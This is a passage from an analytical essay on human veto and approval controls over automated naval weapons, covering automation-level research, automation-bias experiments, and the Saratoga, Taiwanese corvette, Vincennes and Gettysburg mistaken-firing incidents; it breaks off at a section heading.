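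But the jet may not meet the gun's conditions until much later. Suppose it turns towards the ship when it is 6 km away, which leaves 18 seconds before the gun fires. A crew that has already identified the jet needs only 8 seconds to speak and act, but a crew that has paid it no attention must identify it first and needs 23 seconds in all, which is too long. Whether there is enough time for a veto therefore depends partly on what the crew was doing beforehand.

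Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that people control a decision only if they have the time and information to make it. They warn that if a navy holds an operator responsible for stopping wrong shots without enough of either, the operator becomes a scapegoat for faults in the system's design, much as a driver would if a self-driving car handed back control just before a crash.

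### Approval and veto as levels of automation

Engineers often describe the division of work between people and computers with a ten-level scale devised by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, set out the whole scale. These are the levels on either side of the boundary between a firing key and a veto switch:

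| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | Action |

Replacing approval with a time-limited veto looks like a small change because the two are adjacent levels of automation, but it means the weapon will fire if the operator does nothing.

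Level 6 also covers very different arrangements, because the scale doesn't specify how much time the person gets. A system that allows a minute for a veto and one that allows half a second are both at level 6, although the second is effectively at level 7.

A single number also doesn't describe a whole weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, point out that a weapon's targeting, trigger, navigation and movement can each have a different degree of autonomy. A close-in gun in manual mode finds and tracks its own target but waits for a person before firing. It would score high on the scale for finding and tracking, and 5 for firing.

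Researchers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared both with manual control. Participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones, with computer advice of varying quality. According to Mitchell and colleagues, management by consent gave the best performance and left operators with the best understanding of the situation, though they didn't always find it less work. Performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of drones rose.

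This result favours a firing key over a veto switch, but later experiments by Ruff's team didn't reproduce it. With two or four drones, the team found no significant difference between consent and exception. People given a veto usually carried out the computer's announced action themselves before the countdown ended, which probably explains the lack of difference.

The team then kept the number of drones at four and varied the time allowed for a veto. There was still no difference in performance between consent and exception, but a shorter limit made people work harder and perform worse.

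Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the participants either weren't evaluating the computer's recommendations properly or didn't trust them. Poor evaluation would be worse on a warship, because an operator who presses "fire" early to clear an alert from the screen loses the remaining time to notice a mistake.

Supervising several drones is like defending against a mass attack in that one person has to divide attention among several urgent objects. Most other conditions differed from those of a ship's watch. The participants were not under attack, and each worked without a team or a captain.

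### Too much to watch, or too little

A person with plenty of time can still miss the chance to veto. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with a simulator in which one person managed four armed drones on a bombing mission. The 12 participants, aged 20 to 42, included nine air force officers or officer cadets. The researchers assigned three people to each of four levels of automation. At the lower three levels, the participant had to arm and fire every weapon. At the highest, level 6, a warning box counted down for up to 30 seconds, and the computer then armed and fired unless the participant vetoed it.

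Everyone flew one quiet mission, with seven changes of plan, and one busy mission, with thirteen. Some changes removed a target from the list. A red message announced the change, with a sound to draw attention to it, and bombing that target afterwards was a serious mistake.

Participants bombed a cancelled target once in the quiet missions and seven times in the busy ones. Each busy mission was meant to offer three chances to make this mistake, or 36 across the 12 participants, so they made it roughly one time in five. They had received the information and had enough time to act on it.

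The study is less useful for choosing between a key and a veto. Mitchell and colleagues write in their summary that the veto level produced more of these mistakes, but their results show no significant difference between the levels (p = 0.878). The manual level also did worse than the two in between. With three people in each group, one careless participant could have produced the pattern. The veto group's drones did spend less time waiting, which is the usual argument for automatic fire.

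Drones waited mostly because the operator hadn't realised that they needed anything. This accounted for 63% of the total waiting time in the quiet missions and 72% in the busy ones. Time spent in a queue while the operator dealt with another drone accounted for only 5% and 11%. The rest was time the operator spent dealing with the waiting drone's own problem.

These shares are approximate because the researchers inferred attention from which drone the operator had selected, and counted waiting as unnoticed if it fit neither of the other two categories. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a better way of noticing trouble would have helped these operators more than a faster switch.

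A veto would have the same problem in a mass attack. Suppose six missiles and one friendly jet reach the gun's range within a minute, and the operator takes 10 seconds to check each track. Checking all seven takes 70 seconds, so at least one goes unchecked, and the computer fires at it anyway. With a firing key, the gun would not fire at an unchecked track.

Too little activity is also a problem, because vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, tends to fade during a watch. Automatic weapons make the task harder because they are right nearly all the time. If a gun would fire at something friendly once in 5,000 days, as in the earlier example, an operator could serve a whole career without seeing a shot that needed a veto, and would find on every watch that leaving the switch alone was correct.

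None of these experiments tests vigilance over a real watch. The drone missions lasted about half an hour, and the participants knew that something would happen. A sailor may watch a screen for several hours while nothing happens, and the Stark's operator had left his console.

### Disagreeing with the computer

Even an alert operator with enough time will have no use for a veto without some reason to think that the computer is wrong. If the console shows only the track the computer used to make its decision, the operator will see a fast object heading for the ship and agree. Phalanx, for instance, doesn't use IFF, so its own display can't show a friendly aircraft's reply.

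A human veto adds very little safety if the operator relies on the same track as the computer, because an error in the track can mislead both. Suppose the computer mistakes 1 in 1,000 harmless tracks for a missile. An operator with a camera, a flight schedule or a radio call from the pilot might catch nine out of ten of these errors, which reduces the rate to 1 in 10,000. An operator with the same switch and authority but only the computer's track might catch one in ten, which leaves the rate at 9 in 10,000.

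People may also follow the computer even when they have evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. They call the opposite error, rejecting good advice from a computer, algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, said to come from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

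People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the researchers' statistical model estimated a rate of 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more.

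But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, and these participants had good reason to doubt their own. In the practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than chance. People who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from an algorithm, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recruited 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and gave them the same test. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also been to university and were no older than 25. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

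The researchers focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Using a model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the chance of switching to the wrong answer was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

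The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and they knew more about AI. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for these differences and for age and sex. They think military training may explain it, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

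Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be alarming in a warship's crew, but the figure is probably too high. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible kinds of round involved an algorithm, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with an algorithm's advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the algorithm merely agreed with a cadet's correct answer, and a cadet who kept that answer wasn't rejecting advice.

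Of the studies described here, this one has the participants and time limits closest to those of a warship, but its task differs greatly from the job of a sailor with a veto. Participants gave their own answer first and then decided whether to change it, so an idle or stubborn person kept a human judgement, whereas an idle person with a veto switch lets the computer's judgement stand. The experiment also couldn't test what happens when people fail to act because no warning has appeared. It may therefore underestimate how often an operator would let a wrong shot go ahead, though nobody can tell by how much. The cadets also faced no consequences for a mistake, while a sailor has to consider that vetoing a shot at a real missile could sink the ship.

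That last consideration can make it reasonable not to use a veto. Suppose an operator can tell a missile from a friendly aircraft 80% of the time, slightly better than the cadets managed in practice. The table shows what happens if the computer is about to fire 100 shots and this operator vetoes every one that looks wrong.

| Situation | Friendly aircraft saved | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
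| Wartime: 95 missiles, 5 friendly aircraft | 4 | 19 |
| Peacetime: 5 missiles, 95 friendly aircraft | 76 | 1 |

This operator is very useful in peacetime, but in wartime, with the same skill, stops 19 necessary shots to save four aircraft. An operator who trusts the computer in wartime unless there is strong evidence against it therefore isn't necessarily showing automation bias. If better evidence raised the operator's accuracy to 99%, the operator would save all five aircraft in wartime, on average, and let through about one missile.

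Replacing the veto with an approval button wouldn't solve this. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". An approval button would at least keep the weapon from firing when the operator is missing or overwhelmed. But if the operator is present and has only the computer's track to go on, the weapon will usually fire under either system.

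### Reducing the need for a last-second veto

The best way to deal with a lack of time is to make decisions earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a difficult choice arises, from real-time control, which they exercise when it does. Prior control gives people time to think, but they must use it before they know the exact circumstances. Real-time control lets them respond to those circumstances but leaves less time to think. The researchers recommend making as many decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes.

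The more precisely a prior decision describes the target, the more it settles. In their view, a torpedo aimed at a particular ship carries out a decision someone has already made. They are less sure about a mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. An Aegis doctrine statement is most like the mine, since it describes a kind of target rather than a particular one.

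Narrower rules therefore make prior control more useful. If a crew restricts automatic fire to certain directions or speeds, fewer friendly aircraft qualify as targets and fewer shots need a veto. But some missiles and drones no longer qualify either, and operators get worse at spotting the remaining mistakes because they are rarer.

A narrower firing rule is usually still worth adopting, even if it makes the operator less likely to stop a mistaken shot. Suppose a broad rule would fire at 20 friendly aircraft a year and the operator stops 90% of those shots, leaving two. If a narrower rule would fire at only one a year, and an operator who has grown used to a reliable system stops half of such shots, the expected number falls to 0.5.

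Training can address both inattention and automation bias, and the West Point results are somewhat encouraging. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. That suggests including some wrong tracks in drills, so that operators learn to recognize a bad recommendation and get used to stopping it. Drills in which the computer is always right would teach them to agree with it. Training can't give a crew more than 28 seconds against the faster missile, though, or show an operator something that isn't on the screen.

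Crews can also keep the weapon disabled until they need it, as the Aegis team did with the Fire Inhibit Switch in the simulator, so that a distracted operator can't fail to stop a mistaken shot. This works best when the crew gets a warning before the missile comes over the ship's horizon. An aircraft's radar at 3,000 m could detect the same low-flying missile from about 235 km. If the aircraft were within reach of the ship and passed on the warning at once, the crew could have more than four and a half minutes against the faster missile instead of 28 seconds.

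With that much time, the crew can identify the track and check it against what friendly aircraft are doing before turning the key. Without a warning, the crew is already a second short, and turning the key takes more time. The crew also has to notice the warning, and missing it now endangers the ship itself. The Stark's watch team took about two minutes to notice the Iraqi fighter's turn, roughly half the time it had.

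## How were missiles fired by mistake through several interlocks?

On 2 October 1992, the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga accidentally hit the Turkish warship Muavenet with two Sea Sparrows, which are short-range defensive missiles. They killed five of the Turkish crew, including the captain. Lack of time can't explain the accident, because Saratoga's crew took more than 12 minutes to pick out targets, arm the launcher and fire, and had to pass at least five barriers on the way. The US Naval Safety Command's detailed account of the accident draws mainly on the report of the Navy's Court of Inquiry.

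### A drill that nobody called a drill

The two ships were on opposite sides of a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean whose next phase began at midnight. The Saratoga's combat direction center (CDC) was the carrier's version of a CIC. At about 20:30, the officer who ran it decided to open that phase with a simulated missile attack on three "enemy" ships about three miles away, but he didn't make sure everyone involved knew about it.

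The sailors who would operate the missiles were asleep. Just after 23:30, the TAO phoned their supervisor. He soon phoned again and said that if the supervisor didn't hurry, he would call the crew to air defence stations over the loudspeakers. The supervisor woke two petty officers who slept in the aft missile mount, and two more who worked at the target acquisition console in the CDC.

One of the men in the mount first thought it was an exercise. But they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night, and a lieutenant then phoned and urgently told them to start looking for ships.

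The target acquisition operator reached his console at 23:45 and waited several minutes for a headset. Nobody briefed him. The tactical action officer told him to "take" the three ships, a word used for real engagements, and neither that officer nor the ship's weapons coordinator beside him ever used the word "exercise". The operator concluded that the attack was real and passed the three targets to the mount.

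These are the barriers that people then operated, in order:

| Time | Barrier | Who operated it | Why it didn't prevent the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:53 | Permission to "arm and tune" | The TAO, through the weapons coordinator | He gave it without knowing that it meant preparing to fire for real |
| About 23:55 | Arm/inhibit switches | A petty officer at the launcher | He had orders to arm, so he moved them to "arm" |
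| About 23:55 | Safe/operate plugs | The same petty officer | He turned them to "operate" for the same reason |
| 00:04 | Firing-authorised button | The firing operator in the mount | The TAO had given the order "free and take" a minute earlier |
| 00:04:41 | Fire button | The firing operator | The target acquisition operator had just acknowledged that he was about to fire |

The second missile left two seconds after the first. When the target acquisition operator reported the launch, someone in the CDC replied, "What do you mean, birds away?!" Both missiles hit the Muavenet's bridge 17 seconds after launch.

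### One belief behind five barriers

Nothing in the account suggests that a switch or button failed. Before the launcher could fire, someone had to go to it and someone had to press two buttons in the mount. These controls would have prevented a launch caused by a stray signal, an accidental press or a sailor who hadn't armed the launcher, but they couldn't stop sailors who were sure that the ship was under threat and that their officers had ordered them to fire.

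The two men in the mount heard from the officers in the CDC only through the target acquisition operator. He took the officers' orders on one circuit and relayed them to the mount on another, so neither end could hear the other. When the order to "arm and tune" arrived, the petty officer beside the firing operator asked, "Is this the real thing?" The question was the best chance that night to catch the mistake, but it went to the target acquisition operator, who had already made the mistake himself. He said it was real, without checking with the TAO or the weapons coordinator.

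On the way to the launcher, one of the petty officers heard jets preparing to take off, which also seemed to confirm the answer. This was weak evidence, since carriers launch jets during exercises too, but he had no better way to check.

The Court of Inquiry found that the firing operator had made no error, and called him the "trigger" directed by others "and little else". Neither he nor the man beside him knew which ships they were tracking or could independently tell whether a target was friendly or hostile. When he reached the last two barriers in the table, he could therefore only follow the decision others had made.

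The TAO knew that this was a drill, so his permission should have worked differently from the other safeguards. It failed because the petty officers had been trained to understand "arm and tune" as meaning a live engagement, and neither the TAO nor the weapons coordinator knew this. All the officers involved were on their first tour in a ship's own company. Only the coordinator had attended the Navy's school for TAOs, and it hadn't taught him the procedure.

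The Court recommended that crews repeat orders back, which catches misheard words. On the Saratoga, though, the operator seems to have heard the order correctly. If he had repeated "arm and tune", the TAO would presumably have confirmed it. Two other recommendations address the misunderstanding more directly: standard terms that distinguish a drill from live firing, and a checklist for exercises in which nobody is supposed to fire. The Saratoga had neither, and it had no set process for checking how its weapons were configured before a drill.

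A good crew could still make this mistake. One inspector had rated the Saratoga's CDC the best he had seen on any carrier. Five years before the missile firing, in the same series of exercises, one of the ship's jets had shot down a US Air Force aircraft that was playing an opponent. The Naval Safety Command attributes that accident, too, largely to assumptions and informal communication.

### Command by negation

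The Court also recommended new control equipment that would connect the stations better and give the TAO and the weapons coordinator "command by negation" over self-defence weapons. The phrase usually describes a captain's power to overrule an officer, but here it means giving officers the equipment to stop a launch that sailors elsewhere are carrying out.

This would have given the veto to the right person. The TAO knew the ships were friendly, and he had about a minute and a half between his "free and take" order and the first launch. After that launch, only two seconds remained to stop the second missile.

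Even so, he might not have used it. He thought he was supervising a simulation, so the report that the mount needed 45 seconds to get ready gave him no reason to intervene. A veto switch would have needed a display beside it showing that the launcher was armed and had live missiles assigned. The Court may have had something like this in mind when it called for better connections between stations, although the published summary doesn't describe the equipment.

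A latching veto would have been safer if the TAO had set it before the drill started. Like a Fire Inhibit Switch left on red, it would have kept the missiles in the launcher whatever the sailors in the mount believed. The TAO would also have needed only to remember that he was running a drill, rather than notice a mistake during it.

The Court thought that the captain and the officer in charge of the CDC should have been directly involved in the firing sequence so that they could cancel a mistaken order. The CDC officer had planned the drill, so he was well placed to object to live missiles, though he would also have had to recognise that they were live.

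The Navy's first response was more drastic. On 3 October it announced that it would remove certain parts needed for firing from Sea Sparrow systems, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NAVY RESTRICTS MISSILE SYSTEM* (1992). Without those parts, a crew that misunderstood a drill could not fire a missile. Commanders could still keep the system working where a ship needed it for self-defence. Officials expected to make such an exception for the Saratoga itself if it went to help enforce the no-fly zone over Bosnia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths*.

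### The missile from Kaohsiung

The Taiwanese petty officer who launched a Hsiung Feng III missile on 1 July 2016 made the opposite mistake. On the Saratoga, sailors thought a drill was real, while he thought he was practising on a system that was in fact ready to fire. The Control Yuan's *彈劾案文*, a bill of impeachment against nine members of the navy, reconstructs the morning. (The Control Yuan is the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials.)

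The corvette had four missile positions. The crew had fitted simulation devices to positions 1 and 2, which left live missiles in 3 and 4. A launch order reaches each position through a firing plug. A safety notice at the missile console prohibited the crew from connecting these plugs during tests unless they were certain they were going to launch.

Chief Petty Officer Chen Ming-hsiu, who was in charge of fire control, believed that the inspectors coming aboard that morning would want to see the whole system ready, including live missiles. He sent a sailor for four plugs, and the sailor connected them all. When the console's display then failed, Chen had the plugs disconnected so he could repair it, and the sailor left them in the radar room.

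By luck, the live missiles were briefly safe again. Then Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun passed through the radar room, found the plugs and reconnected all four. Accounts of the extra connections conflicted because each described only one of the two occasions.

After the repair, Chen put the console in combat mode to test the firing circuits. He told Kao to enter two imaginary targets and keep everything ready for the inspectors, then left for five to seven minutes to report the repair and get some water. Kao had slept for about four hours, according to *調查報告*, the Control Yuan's report of the same investigation. Left alone, he began to practise a launch. He chose a setting that makes two missiles arrive at the same time, and the console selected positions 1 and 3.

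Position 1 had a simulation device, so nothing launched from it. The missile in position 3 launched at 08:15. Kao pressed "cancel procedure", but the missile flew on for about two minutes and hit the fishing boat.

| Barrier | How it should have been | How it was | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of the plugs | Under an officer's control, with a written record | Five out of the armoury and four handed to a sailor, with no record | The captain and the weapons officer |
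| Firing plugs | None on a live missile | One on each of the two live missiles | Chen the first time, Kao the second |
| Console mode | Back in training mode after the circuit test | Combat mode | Chen, and Kao didn't notice |
| Supervision | A second person present | Kao alone | Chen |
| Launch and confirm buttons | Untouched | Pressed in sequence | Kao |

The Control Yuan mentions no launch key. The only key in its account is the one that the captain used to open the armoury.

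The Taipei Times reported that a vice admiral said Kao had hit the launch button by accident, whereas the Control Yuan describes him deliberately working through the launch procedure. The difference matters for the console's design because a confirm button protects against a slip of the hand, but someone who thinks he is rehearsing will press both launch and confirm to practise the procedure.

Unlike the Saratoga's firing operator, Kao had a screen that identified missiles 3 and 4 as live and showed that missile 3 was ready to fire. The console restarted in the mode it was last in, so a sailor who assumed that it started in training mode could be wrong without having touched the setting.

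### A mistake that outlived several inspections

Chen testified that the ship had connected live missiles at three annual inspections in a row. The Control Yuan found that ten of the twelve ships in the class drew only two plugs for these inspections, enough for the simulation devices, while this ship and one other drew four or five.

The inspectors should have caught this. The inspector who had examined both ships insisted that he always made crews disconnect live missiles. Investigators didn't believe him, partly because sailors from the second ship contradicted him even though they risked getting into trouble.

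The inspectors' scoring sheet had also become less clear. Until 2013, it required crews to test the system with the simulation devices and in training mode. Later versions dropped that wording, and by 2015 the only criterion was whether the system and its accessories, "including" the simulation devices, passed a transmission test. A crew could reasonably wonder whether that covered live missiles too. The sailors had no drill manual to check, because the navy still hadn't written one for this missile nearly six years after it began fitting it to these ships.

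A clerical error defeated another check. The ship was ineligible for the inspection because its captain had been in command for less than three months, and a staff officer at fleet headquarters struck it off the list. But headquarters sent out a list that still included it.

Less than four weeks after the accident, the navy issued a drill procedure that forbade crews from using the plugs and the simulation devices separately. It also promised to redesign the missile system to prevent accidental launches, according to the Taipei Times. A district court convicted Kao, Chen and the weapons officer of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to between 14 months and two years in prison, Liberty Times Net reported.

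### Who would have refused to turn a second key?

Requiring a second person to turn a key as well might have prevented each of these launches, depending on who held the key.

| Holder of the second key | What he knew or believed | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Saratoga: the petty officer beside the firing operator | He had asked whether the attack was real and received a yes | Turns it |
| Saratoga: the target acquisition operator | He believed that the attack was real | Turns it |
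| Saratoga: the TAO | He knew that it was a drill | Refuses, if he understands that the key is for live missiles |
| Taiwan: the weapons officer | He had handed over four plugs for a test | Hard to say |
| Taiwan: Chen | He had ordered the plugs and set combat mode himself | Probably refuses |

Chen caused much of the danger and was wrong about the plugs, but he knew which mode the console was in and did not want to launch anything. A second holder who is wrong about some things can still be a useful check if they are right about something the first has got wrong.

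The weapons officer in effect held a second key, since nobody could connect the plugs until he released them. He handed over four when the chief petty officer asked for them. The captain, who had let him take five from the armoury, later admitted that he hadn't properly understood what having the whole system ready meant. Several officers told the Control Yuan that they didn't know how to operate the weapons and left such details to petty officers. A second key provides no independent check if its holder relies on the person asking for it to judge whether it is safe to hand over.

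Two key-holders can be misled by the same false information, just as two contacts can corrode in the same damp box. For illustration, suppose that in one drill in 1,000, a firing operator comes to believe that the attack is real and tries to fire. With one key, a million drills produce 1,000 mistaken launches. If a second key-holder hears the same orders on the same circuit and refuses one time in 20, there are still 950. If the second key-holder uses the same hardware but has a separate line to the tactical action officer (TAO), and refuses 19 times in 20, the number falls to 50.

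A separate line only helps if somebody uses it, and Sea Sparrow was meant partly to defend against sea-skimming missiles, which may leave no time for a phone call. The crew can avoid that delay by checking when it arms the launcher, before any threat is close. On the Saratoga, about ten minutes passed between the order to "arm and tune" and the launch, more than enough time for someone in the mount to ask the TAO directly whether he wanted live missiles.

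The US Navy has since upgraded its equipment and standardised its checklists and terminology. But the Naval Safety Command reports that in gun and missile systems, sailors still relay orders by voice between separate circuits, as the target acquisition operator did, and that near misses with the same causes still occur.

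## What happens when the crew permits fire on the wrong aircraft?

Unlike the Saratoga's officers, the captains of two other American ships, the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024, meant to fire. Their crews worked the controls as intended, but both captains had misidentified the aircraft.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He could reconstruct much of the engagement to the second because the ship's computers had recorded the radar data and most of the buttons the crew pressed, but not those pressed at the captain's console.

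The ship had opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 06:43 GMT, four minutes before Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. One of the ship's guns then jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointing at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell around the CIC. Captain Will Rogers thought the boats were the more urgent threat and kept his display on them.

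Local orders required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew treated the airliner as a possible enemy from the start. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

The supervisor also had Flight 655's IFF (identification friend or foe) reply. Military and civilian aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III. The supervisor nevertheless saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14.

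Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had matched the code to the wrong aircraft. The supervisor's indicator picked up replies from one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand. He had selected the airliner's track but left the indicator set on the airport for almost 90 seconds. The indicator could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked there, because the weather that morning was carrying radio signals unusually far.

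| Time | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft | Labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | Announced a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Told the task force commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 ft | Held fire and kept sending warnings |
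| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Began reporting a descent soon afterwards |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Launched the first of two missiles |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | First missile hit |

The airliner climbed the whole way, but a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, kept calling out over an internal circuit that it was descending. His own console showed it climbing. Navy medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously make the evidence fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the range, which was falling, and that listeners might have mistaken it for the altitude.

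Several sailors later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that height, but about half a minute after the first missile hit it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the same error in the first public account when he said the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

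The large screens in front of Rogers couldn't show altitude, so he left it to his operators to read it from a small text display. His air-warfare adviser had one directly in front of him but didn't check it. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

### From the key to the launch

The ship's standing orders allowed only the captain or the TAO to release weapons. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. At the airliner's speed, waiting until it was 10 miles away gave him about another minute and a half.

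At 06:54:05 he turned the firing key. Three seconds later, the anti-air warfare coordinator selected the Standard missile. The missile system supervisor asked him to confirm the order, was told it was correct, and pressed "Firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The first missile left three seconds after that. After he turned the key, the crew had 17 seconds to stop the launch, and the missile then flew for 21 seconds. The US Department of Defense's timeline records no attempt to stop or abort it.

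The interlocks had worked, in that they checked whether the crew had done things in the right order. The coordinator had pressed "Engage" several times without choosing a weapon, and each time the system prompted him to select one. The supervisor had pressed a button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times without success, because the coordinator hadn't finished his own steps. But no step compared the captain's reason for firing with the altitude and IFF code stored in the same computers.

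A firing key has only two positions, so turning it records that the captain consents to fire but not what he believes the target is. Rogers thought he was permitting fire at a descending F-14, but the aircraft was an airliner, and the key would have worked the same way if he had known that.

The other approvals had the same limitation. The supervisor checked that the order to fire was genuine, which it was. The task force commander agreed to the engagement and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. But he had no usable live data and, like the second key-holders described earlier, relied on the same mistaken information as the people he was checking, in his case the crew of the Vincennes.

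An officer in the CIC stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and some of his sailors identified it as an airliner. The timeline records no message passing this on to the Vincennes.

The Vincennes also had a working veto on a different weapon, the Phalanx gun. One of its two Phalanxes was out of order, and the other was in automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" on. This confirms that a crew could leave the gun in automatic and still keep it from firing. The airliner never came within the gun's range.

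### Was there an F-14 in the air?

Scharre writes that an F-14 had taken off from the same airport. The official report doesn't support this. It lists one F-14 patrol from Bandar Abbas on each day from 25 June to 2 July, and none on 3 July. The other Iranian aircraft it records leaving the airport around then are a C-130 transport, which took off at almost the moment the missiles launched, and some F-4 fighters that left more than 20 minutes after the airliner was hit. An F-14 may have been on the ground there, and is one possible source of the Mode II signal. (An American F-14 did take off at 06:47, from the carrier Forrestal in the Gulf of Oman.)

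### How much did the false reports matter?

The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about this. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, and said that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker even without the F-14 label.

Some rough arithmetic shows what is at stake. The US Department of Defense lists six scheduled departure times for airliners from Bandar Abbas that day, against one F-14 patrol a day in the preceding week. Ignoring Iran's other military aircraft, that makes the odds 6 to 1 that an aircraft taking off is an airliner. Now suppose that the Mode II code is 20 times as likely if the aircraft is an F-14, that a descent is 10 times as likely if it is an F-14, and that a steady climb is 5 times as likely if it is an airliner.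 (I have invented those three ratios.)

| What the captain believes | Chance that it is an F-14 |
|---|---|
| An aircraft has taken off | 14% |
| It also gave the Mode II code | 77% |
| It gave the code and is descending | 97% |
| It gave the code but is climbing | 40% |
| It is climbing, and the code came from another aircraft | 3% |

On these figures, correcting the altitude alone would have left a 40% chance that the aircraft was an F-14, and Crowe could fairly say that a captain might still fire. Correcting both errors would have made firing very hard to justify.

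The aircraft's silence should have counted for little. The ship sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. Commanders had told arriving ships that commercial aircraft wouldn't answer on the military frequency, and the pilot, busy with two air traffic control centres, probably wasn't listening to the international one. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for.

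### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Scharre wrote in 2018 that no similar Aegis accident had followed the Vincennes. One occurred just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew had ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other jet.

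The Houthis were attacking the strike group. It had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. As the group's air defence commander, the Gettysburg was responsible for protecting the other ships too.

Several systems that should have told the Gettysburg's crew which aircraft were friendly had been failing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which quotes the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16, the data network connecting the ships and jets, had been down for about three hours that evening. IFF had been breaking down for weeks. According to TWZ, the display sometimes showed old replies and sometimes failed to attach a reply to the right track. The sailors on watch didn't know that IFF wasn't working.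 The radar plane overhead also had problems, and the Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.

The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and someone identified the first as a Houthi cruise missile. Once a crew thinks it has accounted for every friendly aircraft, anything else looks hostile. Local orders had created a similar presumption on the Vincennes.

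The captain decided to fire. The published accounts leave out which Aegis setting the ship was using and how the crew used the Fire Inhibit Switch, so nobody outside the Navy can trace each step of the permission to fire, as they can for the Vincennes.

### Nearly five minutes without an order

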